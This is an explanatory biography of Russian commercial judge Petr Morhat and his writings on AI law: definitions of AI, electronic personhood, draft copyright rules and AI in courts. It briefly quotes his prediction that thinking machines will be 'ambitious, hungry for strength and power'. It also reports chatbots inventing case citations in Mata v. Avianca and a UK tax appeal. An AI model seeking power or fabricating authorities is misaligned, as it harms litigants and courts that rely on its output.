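# Petr Morhat: career and writings on artificial intelligence law

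## Career and first books on artificial intelligence law

Petr Mechislavovich Morhat (Пётр Мечиславович Морхат; some journals spell the surname Morkhat) is a Russian commercial-court judge and legal scholar. Since 2017 he has published books and articles on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could hold legal rights and duties, who owns what such a system produces, and how much of a court's work it could take over.

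Most of the dates for Morhat's career come from the bylines of his articles. The most detailed early byline, in *Improvement of the Russian legislation in terms of regulating the legal status* (Morhat, November 2018), lists him as a candidate of legal sciences, a judge of the Arbitrazh Court of the Moscow Region, and a lecturer at the institute of advanced training of the Kutafin Moscow State Law University. *On the Issue of the Legal Definition of the Term «Artificial Intelligence»* (Morhat, 2018), published earlier that year, lists the same degree and court but no lectureship. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Proceedings* (Morhat, 2019) also gives that degree and court. By July 2024 he was a doctor of legal sciences and a judge of the Arbitrazh Court of the Moscow District, according to the byline of *Сравнительно-правовое исследование позиционирования искусственного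 интеллекта в судебном процессе* (Morhat, 2024), a comparative study of AI in court proceedings.

Russia has two research degrees in law. The lower, the candidate's degree, requires a dissertation and is roughly equivalent to a PhD, which is how it tends to be translated on English-language journal pages. The higher, the doctorate, requires a second dissertation, usually written some years later by someone who has already published extensively.

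The arbitrazh courts are the Russian state courts for commercial disputes. English bylines often translate the name as "arbitration court", which is misleading because arbitration in English means a private tribunal chosen by the parties. The state courts and private tribunals can conflict. *Russian court imposes anti-arbitration injunction on Google Ireland Ltd* (Practical Law, 2025) reports that the arbitrazh court of the city of Moscow issued an injunction to halt a private arbitration that Google Ireland was pursuing, with a possible penalty of about 800 million dollars for disobeying it.

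A commercial case starts in a regional court, goes on appeal to a second court, and may then reach a district court in cassation, a review of whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The yearly statistical review by the Judicial Department at the Supreme Court, *Обзор судебной статистики о деятельности федеральных арбитражных судов в 2024 году* (2025), lists the district courts as the cassation level. According to an order by Russia's Supreme Court (2026), a 2023 case from the Moscow Region court went to the Tenth Arbitrazh Appeal Court, which ruled on 1 August 2025, then to the Moscow District court, which ruled on 28 November, and then to the Supreme Court. Morhat's move from the Moscow Region court to the Moscow District court therefore took him two levels up, to the court that reviews his former colleagues' decisions.

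The evidence for that move is one byline. The street address beneath it, 18 Academician Sakharov Avenue, is the one Morhat gave in 2019 as a judge of the Region court, so it does not help confirm the change. The date of his doctorate is also approximate. The bibliography of his 2024 article lists his dissertation, on the legal personality of AI in intellectual property law, under 2018, but gives no university or date of defence. Since he is still a "candidate" in the 2019 byline, he probably received the degree after writing the dissertation, though bylines can be some months out of date.

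None of these articles names his law school or the subject of his candidate dissertation. The president appoints arbitrazh judges by decree, so there should be a dated decree appointing him to each of his two courts, but the articles cite neither. His post in 2025 and 2026 is undocumented.

### Teachers and books

In a book review titled *Искусственный интеллект в правовом пространстве* ("Artificial intelligence in the legal space"), Valery Grebennikov (2018) places Morhat in the scholarly school of Gennady Maltsev, a legal scholar and corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences who had died by then. Grebennikov also names Igor Ponkin, a law professor, as Morhat's scientific consultant, the Russian title for the senior scholar who guides a doctoral dissertation. Ponkin also came from Maltsev's school and had first trained as a military nuclear physicist. In 2018 he was publishing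 on AI and law with A. I. Redkina.

"School" is a loose word here, since Grebennikov, who headed a department at the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia, does not say that Maltsev supervised Morhat's candidate dissertation or taught him in any particular place. Morhat's intellectual debt to Maltsev is easier to document. In the article on defining AI, Morhat cites Maltsev's 800-page *Social Foundations of Law* alongside a paper by Ponkin and Redkina on AI and intellectual property. Morhat's 2019 article also lists another 2018 book, *Law and Artificial Intelligence*, with Morhat as author and Ponkin as editor.

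Apart from that volume, Grebennikov lists five titles from two years:

| Title (in English) | Year | Kind of book | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence: a Legal View* | 2017 | monograph | 257 |
| *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence Units: a Civil-Law Study* | 2018 | monograph | 113 |
| *Intellectual Property Law and Artificial Intelligence* | 2018 | monograph | 121 |
| *Artificial Intelligence. Law. Technologies. Economics. Management* | 2018 | bibliography | 131 |
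| *Artificial Intelligence and Law* | 2018 | master's course programme | 123 |

The Moscow house Unity-Dana published all four of the 2018 books, and the Institute of State-Confessional Relations and Law stood behind the first. (The English reference list in Morhat's November article gives the intellectual property book 113 pages. This looks like a slip, because the Russian list in the same article attaches that figure to the book on legal personality, as Grebennikov does.)

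The five titles total 745 pages, but only three are monographs, and the two from 2018 are short. Each has an introduction, three chapters and a conclusion. The book on legal personality has 200 footnotes and the one on intellectual property has 177, well over one per page, and Grebennikov remarks on how much foreign literature they cite. The bibliography and the course programme were meant to give Russian law faculties teaching material. According to the review, nobody else in Russia had yet published a book on the subject.

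### The AI unit

Morhat uses the term "AI unit" (юнит искусственного интеллекта) for the carrier of AI, whether a system, an object, a device or an agent. A chatbot and a delivery robot are both AI units. He needed the term because "artificial intelligence" names a technology, and a technology cannot sign a contract or cause a crash. He describes the unit's legal position as the "attractor" of the field, the point on which all its other questions converge.

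That position depends on legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Objects do not have it, but humans do, and so do companies, which can own property, sue and go bankrupt. So personality is not reserved for humans, and much of the Russian debate is about how far the precedent of companies extends. Gadzhiev and Voynikanis (2018), in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права* ("Can a robot be a subject of law?"), treat civil-law concepts as flexible and expect practical demand to decide which model of personality and liability the law adopts. Tiutcheva (2022) compares AI with people and with companies and concludes that the law cannot apply either kind of personality to AI in full. The dispute continues, with Uvarkin (2026) arguing in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* that the law will not recognise algorithmic systems as its subjects at all.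 Morhat gives his own answer in his doctoral dissertation.

### The scientific definition

Giving AI a legal status requires a definition of AI, and in 2018 lawyers had not agreed on one. *Artificial intelligence vs judicial discretion*, a later article on automation in the courts, quotes Morhat as attributing this to "a lack of clarity what is exactly intelligence". His own definition avoids this problem by listing abilities. The version he published in November 2018 is a single sentence containing eight groups of them.

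The definition begins by describing AI as a "fully or partly autonomous", self-organising system of hardware and software, either virtual or cyber-physical (joined to machinery that acts in the world). A few paragraphs earlier the unit was the carrier of AI, but here AI is itself "a system (unit)". This may not be a problem for a lawyer, since a court would have to deal with the system, but it means the definition describes a class of machines rather than intelligence itself.

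"Fully or partly" sets a low threshold for autonomy, since a thermostat is partly autonomous. Further down, Morhat sets a stricter requirement by applying "independent (autonomous)" to several abilities. The system must gather information and experience, search, make decisions and devise tests by itself.

The definition next requires that the system be "not alive in the biological sense". Grebennikov's review, which reached its journal on 19 June 2018, made one criticism of the earlier definition, that it did not stress that the thing being defined is not living. Morhat's article five months later, in November, included the condition, which suggests that he took the advice, although the article does not say so. The condition fits poorly with another phrase in the same sentence, which counts "bio-cybernetic" systems as AI. A computer that used cultured nerve cells would be bio-cybernetic and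 partly alive, and the definition gives no way to decide whether it counts as AI.

The abilities are "synthesised (emulated)" by software. The first group covers human-like thinking: recognising, understanding and generating images and languages, along with reasoning, reflection, modelling and generalisation. Morhat requires only emulation and the "demonstration" of such acts, so he does not have to prove that a machine really understands anything. A court could look at what the system does. The weakness is the term "human-like" (антропоморфно-разумный), which reintroduces the unclear idea of intelligence under another name.

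Several groups in Morhat's definition concern learning. The system must accumulate experience, learn from its own mistakes, and adapt to changing conditions while maintaining homeostasis, a stable internal state. It must also run a genetic search, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, and combines and varies them to produce the next generation. This is an odd requirement for a general definition, because genetic search is one technique among many. Most of today's well-known systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Morhat also requires algorithms of "self-homologation" but does not explain the term.

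The sixth group includes creative decision-making, setting and solving problems, and proving mathematical theorems. In 2018, mainly specialised programs proved theorems, but general language models now do so as well. Creative decision-making matters most to Morhat's wider project, because the question of who owns a machine's work arises only if the machine can make something that would count as creative.

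The last ability, contact with the physical world, is the only optional one, so a program with no body can qualify. The system senses signals, reacts to them and tests its surroundings if someone has equipped it to do so.

The text separates the eight groups of abilities with semicolons, with no "and" or "or" to show whether a system needs all of them. If a system needs all but the last, which is optional, hardly any existing system qualifies. A large language model of the kind behind current chatbots, for example, handles language and reasoning and solves problems, but it does not normally run a genetic search. Its internal numbers also usually stay fixed after release, so it learns from its own mistakes only within a task or when its developer trains it again. If the list instead describes typical abilities, the same model fits, and so do many simpler programs. This ambiguity is tolerable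 in scholarship but not in a statute that a judge has to apply.

### The draft for the 2006 information law

Morhat accepted that a statute needs different wording. The same article proposes adding a point 21 to Article 2, which defines terms, of Federal Law No. 149-FZ of 2006, Russia's general law on information and information technology. The draft defines AI as an autonomous complex of software, or of software and hardware, with a human-computer interface. It is either a virtual computing system or a cyber-physical one with sensors and actuators (motors and other parts that let a machine act). It has emulated abilities of human-like thought and speech, learning and self-learning, self-organisation and self-testing, and "creative (heuristic) activity", which may draw on accumulated data.

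The draft drops genetic search, homeostasis, theorem proving and self-homologation. It also drops "not alive", which a complex of software and hardware hardly needs. These cuts make the draft easier to apply, but only commas separate the remaining groups of abilities, so it also leaves open whether a system needs all of them. Other changes narrow the draft. It says "autonomous" instead of "fully or partly autonomous". It also adds an interface, which could raise doubts about whether it covers a program that deals only with other programs, such as a trading algorithm, unless an operator's control screen is enough.

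Two systems that Morhat discusses in 2024 are a fair test of his formal definitions of AI. System 206, which courts in Shanghai use, checks filings, analyses evidence and prepares draft judgments, but a human judge must approve each judgment before it takes effect. The system is partly autonomous, which the scientific definition allows. Under the draft statute, a lawyer could argue that a tool that always needs a judge's approval is not autonomous. COMPAS, an American program, uses more than 130 factors to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its risk scoring involves no creative activity or self-testing, so it would be hard to fit under either definition on a strict reading. Yet the 2024 article treats it as AI without reservation, which suggests that Morhat's working use of the term is much broader than his formal definitions.

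The draft describes sensors and actuators, but the thinking it requires is "speech-and-thought" (речемыслительный) activity, so a driverless car that steers by camera and never handles language might fall outside it. The scientific definition would cover the car more easily, because it gives languages only as one example of what a system may recognise or generate. A chatbot fits the draft better than the car because it has an interface, handles language and works from accumulated data. The only obstacle is the requirement of self-learning.

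These boundaries would have mattered beyond the information law. The same 2018 article proposes Civil Code rules on who owns results that AI creates autonomously, and those rules describe a "complex" of AI software and hardware in nearly the same words as point 21. Article 2 defines terms only for the purposes of its own law, so a court deciding an ownership dispute could have used the definition, but the draft would not have required it to.

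## Legal personality and authorship in his doctoral research

Morhat's 2018 doctoral dissertation is titled *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence in the Field of Intellectual Property Law: Civil Law Problems*. He published two articles on the same subject that year. *The Concept of Hybrid Authorship* (Morhat, 2018), from August, addresses who the author is when an AI unit helps to make something or makes it alone. The November article presents draft legislation as the outcome of a "comprehensive study". Neither article mentions the dissertation, but the subject and year match, so they probably report its main results.

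The dissertation covers legal personality and intellectual property together because an AI unit could own the music it generated only if it were a legal person. Otherwise the music would belong to somebody else or to nobody.

### The electronic person

An AI system with its own legal personality is often called an "electronic person". In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused.

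Morhat gave his own definition of "electronic person" in his 2018 books. Grebennikov praises it as unique and very valuable to legal science but does not quote it, and neither article repeats it. Grebennikov does explain that Morhat uses the term for the specific legal personality of an AI unit, so it refers to a legal status rather than a type of machine. A court would have to check whether the law had granted a robot this status, as it would with a company, because examining the robot could not settle the question.

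Morhat's dissertation is about ownership, whereas the European proposal was mainly about damage. The two are connected because a machine that has to pay for damage needs money, and income from its own works would be one source. Morhat's book on legal personality also covers liability for what an AI unit does or fails to do.

### Multimodal legal personality

In the August article, Morhat describes the legal personality of AI units as "multimodal", meaning that the law could apply any of several models, depending on the situation and on the unit's function and purpose. For example, the same composing program might be a tool when a musician uses it to tidy up a score, and something closer to an author when it writes a whole piece by itself.

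This differs from the legal personality of humans and companies. An adult's legal capacity does not normally change from one task to the next. A company's powers can be limited, but anyone dealing with the company can look up what it is. A record label that wants to buy a track made by a multimodal AI unit would first have to find out which model applied when the track was made. The August article gives no rule for choosing between the models, so the label could not be sure whom to pay.

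Morhat also uses the word "personality" loosely, since his range of models includes some in which the AI unit has no rights at all. A lawyer could fairly object that a tool has no legal personality, so it cannot have a special mode of it. The idea works better as a methodological claim that legislators should not pick one status for every AI system in advance.

### Six answers to the question of authorship

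Existing Russian law treats authors as human. Mikhail Kuznetsov (2024), in *Электронное лицо как продукт искусственного интеллекта* ("The electronic person as a product of artificial intelligence"), cites Article 1257 of the Civil Code, which defines the author of a work as the citizen whose creative labour made it. Morhat argues that this rule is becoming hard to apply. By 2018, programs could compose and perform a complete piece of music after a user chose a tempo and a genre. A robot called Paul drew portraits in the style of the artist who had programmed it. Morhat lists six possible holders of the copyright in a machine-written text: the owner of the texts the machine processed, the programmer, the computer, the computer's owner, the creator of the machine-learning system, and the user.

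He then sorts the possible solutions into six concepts. In the "machine-centred" concept, the AI unit is the full author of what it makes. This concept departs furthest from Article 1257 and requires the most legal personality, since an author can own rights, license them and sue over them. Somebody would also have to do these things on the machine's behalf, and he does not say in his article who would.

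The opposite, "anthropocentric" concept treats the AI unit as a tool, like a typewriter, but does not settle which human gets the rights. Morhat names five candidates: the person who had the basic idea, the user who operates the unit, the manufacturer of the computer system, the owner of the underlying software, and the owner of the hardware. The typewriter comparison does not fit the manufacturer well, since the maker of a typewriter has no claim on a novel typed on it. Morhat also mentions a variant in which the law creates a fictional human author for technical purposes and passes the rights to one of the same five.

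A third possibility is to treat the AI unit as a hired worker and its output as a "service work", the Russian term for a work that an employee creates as part of the job. The attraction is that the law already has rules for such works. Under the Civil Code, the employer normally receives the exclusive right to use the work and to control its use by others. But the employee remains the author, so the concept still needs an author to put in the employee's place. In Morhat's wording, the law would *presume* the output to be a service work. This may avoid the problem, since a presumption could give the employer the right without anyone having to prove that a machine was an employee.

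Under the concept of "vanishing" or zero authorship, a work has no author. In the version Morhat describes, the AI unit is a "social agent" with no intellectual property rights, and everything it makes passes automatically into the public domain. That avoids any dispute over ownership, but a company that had paid for the system could not stop competitors from copying the system's output. But Morhat also quotes A. Gurko, who holds that works of "machine creativity" have no authors but can still have right holders, who may put their names on them. Morhat later took a similar approach in his own draft law.

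Hybrid authorship, the subject of the August article, makes the AI unit a kind of co-author with a human. The human could be the person who had the idea, the user, or the owner of the software or hardware. Morhat considers this less radical than recognising the AI unit as a holder of rights in its own name. He objects, however, that while co-authors can agree in advance how to divide income and obligations, such an agreement with an AI unit makes little sense.

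The objection is sound for an AI unit without legal personality, which has no bank account and cannot be held to a promise. It would be weaker against an electronic person that could own property and sign contracts through a representative, as a company does. So hybrid authorship does not really avoid the question of personality, because a machine could be a co-author in more than name only if it had much of the legal status that hybrid authorship was supposed to make unnecessary.

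Morhat also reports objections from other scholars. According to Robert Yu, some countries require each co-author's contribution to qualify for copyright on its own, and each co-author to intend to merge the contributions into one whole. A work made with an AI unit would probably fail these tests. Pamela Samuelson considered joint authorship between the programmer and the user, with no rights for the machine, and found three difficulties: the user has less interest in sharing authorship than the programmer has, the user gains by denying that the program played a creative part, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards what part the program played.

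Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu describe a wider division of rights, among everyone who contributes, even slightly or indirectly, to an invention made by an AI unit. They count programmers, suppliers of data or templates, the people who test and adjust the system, its owners, its operators, investors, the public or the state, and the AI unit itself. Morhat calls this the least correct model because most of these contributions are too slight to justify a share. He also argues that if all the contributors shared the income from a patent, each would receive too little for the patent to fully serve any of its main purposes, such as rewarding invention.

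The argument about income is the better of the two. A patent is supposed to encourage spending on research, and a one-eighth share gives each party much less reason to spend. But the argument assumes roughly equal shares, and a law could instead give most of the income to one party and small fixed payments to the rest. The claim about slight contributions is also too general, because a programmer or an investor may have contributed a great deal to the system, even if neither had any part in the particular invention. The main difficulty is deciding how far back from the invention to count contributions.

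Morhat's last concept is "contamination", in the linguistic sense of blending. It covers difficult cases in which several of the other concepts apply at once, with different weights. Suppose a studio's employee writes a chorus, has a program polish it, and then has the program write the verses alone. The program is a tool for the chorus, but for the verses it could be an author or a hired worker. This concept is the closest to multimodal personality, but Morhat offers no way to work out the weights.

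In August he concluded that none of the concepts is wholly right or wholly wrong, and that putting any of them fully into effect would require some legal reform. The need for reform is less obvious for the tool concept than for the others, since Article 1257 already assumes that a human does the creative work.

### The draft amendments to Article 1228

In a November paper, Morhat chose between the options he had earlier classified. Grebennikov had criticised the books for proposing no specific legislation, and this paper proposes adding two paragraphs to Article 1228 of the Civil Code. Article 1228 sets general rules for all results of intellectual activity, the Code's term for protected creations such as works, inventions and programs, so the change would have affected patents as well as copyright.

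| Provision | Circumstances | Holder of the rights |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 5 | A citizen makes a substantial personal creative contribution, and AI gives technical, informational or advisory help | That citizen |
| Paragraph 6(1) | An AI system creates the result autonomously | The producer of the system |
| Paragraph 6(2) | The same, but the producer has licensed the system or its capabilities to someone | The licensee, who may be a person or a company |
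| Paragraph 6(3) | The same, but the producer has released the system under an open licence | A citizen whose creative contribution was significant as a basis for the result; if there is none, the result enters the public domain |

Paragraph 6 defines "autonomously" as without a substantial personal creative contribution by a human. The output therefore counts as autonomous even if a person starts the program and chooses the settings.

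If, for example, a composer writes a melody and plans the harmony, then uses a program to suggest orchestration and correct the notation, paragraph 5 would give the composer all the rights to the piece. The company that made the program would get none, however useful the program was. This is close to existing law, since Article 1228 already denies authorship to people who give an author only technical or advisory help, and paragraph 5 would treat the AI system the same way.

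If the company runs the program in its own office, without a composer, and the program generates a piece, the company holds the rights as the producer under paragraph 6(1).

If the company instead licenses the program to a game studio, and someone there enters a tempo and a genre and receives a finished track, the studio owns the track under paragraph 6(2). This applies whether the studio has a copy of the program or uses it online, because the draft covers a licence to use the system's "capabilities".

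The outcome changes if the company releases the program under an open licence, which lets anyone use it on published terms. The studio enters the same tempo and genre and gets the same track, but the track passes into the public domain under paragraph 6(3) because nobody has made a significant creative contribution. The studio would therefore have a reason to pay for a closed program even if a free one were just as good, since only the closed one would let it own the music. Morhat does not explain why ownership should depend on the type of licence.

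The composer might also have a claim in the open-licence case. Under paragraph 6(3), the composer holds the rights if the program built the track on the composer's melody and that contribution was significant as a basis for the result. But paragraph 6 applies only if no human made a substantial creative contribution. The Russian text uses the same root for the contribution that must be absent, which is "substantial" (существенный), and the one that gives the composer the rights, which is of "substantial significance" (существенное значение). On the most natural reading, paragraph 6 therefore doesn't apply to any case where someone meets the test in paragraph 6(3).

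The draft's two conditions can be read as compatible. On this reading, the opening words would cover contributions to making the finished piece, and the open-licence rule would cover earlier work on which the program built. A composer who supplied an old melody but took no part in generating the track would then qualify. The August article gives this reading slight support, because it separates the person who conceives the basic idea of a work from the user who operates the AI unit. However, the draft does not distinguish between these two kinds of contribution, and the reading creates another oddity, because the same composer would have no claim to the track if the program were closed. Under paragraph 6, the rights would then go to the licensee.

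The two paragraphs also leave a gap between them. Suppose the composer writes the verses of a song and the program writes the chorus. The program has done more than give technical or advisory help, so paragraph 5 does not clearly apply. The composer's contribution is substantial, so paragraph 6 does not apply either. Morhat considered hybrid authorship for this situation in August, but the November draft has no rule for it. A court would probably read paragraph 5 broadly and give the composer the whole song, or apply the existing rules about human authors.

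Even where the rules are clear, they depend on facts that are hard to prove. Samuelson's warning about users also applies to Morhat's draft. A musician who uses an open-licence program and wants to own the result has a reason to exaggerate the human share, and the finished recording may not show which parts the musician contributed. The draft sets no standard for a "substantial" contribution and does not assign the burden of proving one.

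The word "producer" is also ambiguous. In August Morhat distinguished the manufacturer of the computer system from the owner of its software and the owner of its hardware, but the November draft has only a "producer of the complex". If one company wrote the composing program and another built the machine that runs it, either might claim the rights to the music. The draft does not cover outright sales either. If a studio bought a composing machine without a licence agreement, the manufacturer would, under the wording of paragraph 6(1), keep the rights to the machine's music.

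Finally, paragraph 6 specifies a rights holder but no author. Copyright in Russia normally lasts for the author's lifetime and 70 years after death, a term that cannot be applied to a company-owned track with no human author. The draft would have needed a separate rule on how long protection lasts.

### His advice on timing

The draft gives the AI unit no rights under any of its branches. Morhat wrote his dissertation on the legal personality of AI, but he did not ask the legislature to grant it. Given the state of the technology, he saw no pressing need in August, or in the foreseeable future, to make AI units holders of copyright or patents. He thought intellectual property law needed substantial changes, but not a hasty reconstruction of the whole system to accommodate a new kind of person.

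In the more specific November article, Morhat wrote that, apart from the amendments to Article 1228 and the definition of AI for the information law, no further legislation on the subject, including on personality, would be necessary for at least two or three years, or until about the end of 2021. He made exceptions for two matters he considered urgent: smart contracts (programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement) and liability for the military use of autonomous weapons equipped with AI. He had touched on both in his other work but left them outside this study, so the article proposes no wording for either.

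His draft is surprisingly cautious compared with the rest of the article. The abstract predicts that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for strength and power" and more intelligent than the people who build them, and the introduction calls existing regulation hopelessly behind the technology. Yet the draft treats the most autonomous machine as something that a producer owns and a customer licenses. This is partly because the predictions concern future machines, while the draft was for the systems of 2018. The caution also fits his multimodal approach, which lets the law treat AI units as tools for now and give some of them another status later.

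## Artificial intelligence in the courts

*Judicial AI as a way to overcome judicial discretion*, published in 2018, was one of Morhat's first articles on the courts. Discretion is a judge's freedom to choose where the law allows more than one outcome, such as how much to award for moral harm. Valentina Rodikova's *Artificial intelligence vs judicial discretion* quotes a 2018 work in which Morhat, himself a serving judge, described a judge's personal conviction as "an outright opportunity for arbitrary judgment". A program that treated like cases alike would reduce the arbitrariness, but someone would have to use discretion in choosing the past judgments it learned from.

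Another article from 2018, *Opportunities, directions, features and problems of functioning and engaging of artificial intelligence* (Morhat, 2018), gives AI much less power. It concludes that the state may use AI only as an instrument and must not give it autonomous functions. (The catalogue lists the author only as P. M. Morhat, but the article is almost certainly his because the title refers to AI "units", his own term.) The article is about public administration, but courts are also state authorities, so the same reasoning would rule out a machine that decides cases.

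### Three roles

Morhat's 2019 article in the *Herald of Civil Procedure* discusses an AI unit as a companion to a judge, as a companion to a lawyer, and as an "electronic judge", which would decide the case itself rather than help a human who remains in charge. In 2024, Morhat listed the tasks he had considered for AI in the courts: supervisory checks, handling information and documents, expert analysis, and language analysis.

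In 2019 Morhat treated the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence in the courts as largely theoretical, because courts had not yet adopted it widely. One problem he raised was how a machine would identify, understand and interpret the law that applies to a case. This problem is most serious for an electronic judge, because a human judge who checks an AI companion's work can correct its misreading of the law, and an opponent can challenge a mistake by a lawyer's companion in open court.

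His two 2024 articles describe real systems and cases that fit these roles. They appeared five weeks apart, and the second, published in September, is his latest documented work on the subject.

### China and the judge's companion

Morhat's July 2024 article compares China, the United States and Russia, and China gets the most detailed treatment. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI included a short passage on "smart courts". Such courts need data, and a public database of Chinese judgments now holds more than 130 million documents. Shanghai's System 206 works through a case in four stages:

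| Stage | What System 206 does, according to Morhat |
|---|---|
| Filing | Checks whether the court can accept the case, reminds the party to pay the fee, and generates procedural documents |
| Before the hearing | Identifies the claims, defences and causes of the dispute, checks whether the evidence is complete and reliable, and prepares a hearing plan with a list of questions |
| Hearing | Establishes the undisputed facts and each side's position, runs paperless cross-examination, and drafts the record |
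| Judgment | Finds legislation and similar cases, and drafts a decision by analogy with another case |

The fee reminder is clerical work, but checking the reliability of evidence and drafting a decision are close to judging. Morhat sees Xiao Zhi, a so-called AI judge in Hangzhou, as a further step from assistant to potential participant. In a private loan dispute, it suggested arguments, assessed evidence and recommended a decision, and the human judge finished the case in under 30 minutes. Because the judge had to approve the result, Xiao Zhi is still what the 2019 article calls a companion.

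Morhat reports that trial operation of the Shanghai system covered 495,864 cases in 2016 alone. He says it made judges' work much simpler and indirectly contributed to a cut in China's quota of judges from 210,000 to 120,000 in 2017. His source does not appear to support that link. The footnote cites a 2018 essay, *Judicial Reforms Under Xi Jinping*, and the web address points to a sentence that starts "Upon its completion in 2017" and ends with the two figures. The cut therefore seems to have come from a reform of the judiciary, which fits Morhat's word "quota". A system on trial in one city could also hardly have removed 90,000 judges, 43 per cent of the national total, within a year.

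Morhat is more careful about the pressure on the judges who remain. Chinese judges who reject the software's recommendation must explain why in writing. Morhat gives no date for the rule, but Anton Chudesenko (2025), in a comparative article on AI in court proceedings, traces it to a 2016 statement by the Supreme People's Court. The software also monitors judgments for departures from general practice. Morhat fears that judges will become prejudiced about cases that fall outside the statistical pattern and will find it hard to reject its recommendations.

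The fear is reasonable, because a judge who follows the machine's recommendation does not have to explain the decision. The recommendations are also likely to be worst in unusual cases, since the machine was trained on ordinary ones. But the system Morhat describes is close to the one he wanted in 2018, which would limit judicial discretion, and he does not discuss this tension. He still considers China's approach more constructive than France's, which he says completely blocks the development of AI for predicting court decisions.

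### American courts and the lawyer's companion

Morhat's main American example of a judge's companion is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He says it is highly accurate and describes its use for prisoners seeking parole. In a Wisconsin case, the program assessed Eric Loomis unfavourably. Morhat finds it notable that Loomis, on appeal, disputed only how the program's algorithms assessed defendants, not whether using it was lawful.

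This account is misleading. The trial court used the score when it sentenced Loomis, and he argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept its method secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to consider such scores but not to treat them as decisive. The secrecy matters for Morhat's proposals because nobody can check a method that the developer will not disclose. He addresses this in his September article, *A comparative legal study of the practice of considering legal disputes* (Morhat 2024), citing research by D. Lim, who found that trade-secret law lets developers hide changes to a system even from the police who use it, which makes bias hard to prove.

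Morhat's example of AI as a lawyer's companion is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to prepare a filing that cited earlier judgments. The court asked for copies, found that the judgments did not exist, and fined Mata's lawyers. Morhat pairs this with a British case in which Felicity Harber, who was not a lawyer, appealed against a tax penalty of £3,265.11 and cited nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false but upheld the penalty. It also noted that the other participants have to spend time and money checking such citations.

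Morhat also sees benefits in this role. He cites work by E. V. Kupchina on American services that guide people through litigation and predict its outcome, and he expects their accuracy to improve. To address invented citations, he proposes requiring any party that uses generative AI to verify that its material is accurate, well-founded and lawful. If someone deliberately used AI to deceive the court, the court would pass the information to law enforcement. This sensibly separates Harber's mistake from fraud. When he wrote, Morhat knew of no Russian case about a claim written by AI.

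### Where AI should begin

The July article predicts that AI will soon enter Russian courts. Software had already begun distributing cases among judges in September 2019, and a planned "Online Justice" service was to generate draft decisions from the case file.

Morhat recommends that courts start using artificial intelligence in two kinds of dispute. The first is disputes under simplified procedure, in which a judge decides smaller or undisputed claims on the documents without a hearing. The second is disputes that rest on reliable digital data. A claim for an unpaid invoice, with an electronic contract and bank records, would fit both.

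The availability of reliable data is a better test of whether a case suits AI than the use of simplified procedure. The September article describes a copyright case that began in simplified procedure, in which Reface Technologies sued another company for using its video. The defendant argued that deepfake processing had put the video outside copyright. The court disagreed because the defendant had made no personal creative contribution through the processing, and it awarded compensation. A program trained on routine claims would have had little relevant data for this dispute.

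The article is also unclear about how much AI would do in these cases. Its conclusions mention only introducing AI, but its abstract describes AI as an "autonomous participant" in the proceedings. That could mean anything from sorting documents unsupervised to deciding the claim. The 2018 article on public administration would have excluded autonomous functions altogether.

Morhat wants independent outside experts, or a public body that supervises the AI used by state authorities, to be involved in assessing evidence. Chinese pilot projects use face and emotion recognition to test testimony, and he considers them unreliable. He also describes how Detroit police arrested a man named Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. These examples support his proposal, because a judge who sees only the system's output would struggle to find such errors. Morhat does not say in the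 article who would appoint the supervisors or whether a litigant could see their findings.

### Personality again

In his last conclusion in July, on legal personality, Morhat says that AI must not have the same status as a human, but that the law could use a legal fiction modelled on the company or create a new electronic person. In 2018 he had seen no pressing need to give AI units rights as authors or inventors. His new reason for a special status is liability. Without new legal constructs, he argues, developers and others will understate how autonomous their systems are, or make the relevant facts harder to establish, to escape responsibility.

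Whether they would do so depends on who has to pay. If the law holds the user responsible, as E. V. Vavilin proposes in work that Morhat cites, a developer gains by calling the system a mere tool. But if the system were an electronic person, the developer would gain by exaggerating its autonomy, because the injured party would then have to sue a machine that might own nothing. The law could require the electronic person to hold insurance or capital, but the article proposes neither.

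Russian cases in the September article suggest a simpler answer. Sberbank challenged fines for contacting debtors more than the permitted eight times a month, arguing that calls by its automated agent were not telephone negotiations. In three cases the courts rejected this argument because it makes no difference to a debtor whether the caller is a machine or a person. The bank was responsible for the calls however autonomous the agent was, so it had nothing to gain from describing the agent as more or less autonomous. Hidden facts are a separate problem, which the outside supervision Morhat recommends for evidence would address better than a new legal status would.

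Morhat says he agrees with Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, that AI must not have the status of a human or a judge. Zorkin accepts that AI can produce legally significant results and help to move part of the justice system online, but warns against giving it personal rights by analogy with people. The two may agree on less than Morhat suggests. According to the headline of the news report Morhat cites, Zorkin opposed giving AI legal personality, with no exception for a status modelled on companies.

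Viktor Momotov, a member of the Supreme Court's Presidium, accepts "weak" AI, which drafts decisions and checks that a file is complete, but rejects "strong" AI as a participant in proceedings. In his view, only a human judge has the necessary fairness, decency and respect for the parties. His objection concerns who may judge, so it would apply even to a machine with its own legal personality.

Morhat draws his positive case from two pairs of scholars. He agrees with Gadzhiev and Voynikanis that the law already needs a way to resolve disputes involving autonomous robots, and that the company is the most flexible model. O. A. Yastrebov and M. A. Aksenova propose an alternative for public law, in which an organisational arrangement that uses AI would be registered as an electronic person. They leave its liability and the conditions for granting the status open to debate. Morhat wants a new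 construct because of liability, so their proposal leaves his main problem unsolved.

The journal published three rounds of review with the article, all completed within the twelve days between submission and publication. In the second round, the anonymous referee asked Morhat to state all his conclusions and to justify his position on personality, objecting that he "only writes" that the company model or the electronic person is a possible solution. The published version has short paragraphs on both pairs of scholars and a fourth conclusion, on personality, while the first review quotes only three. Morhat probably added at least the conclusion in response.

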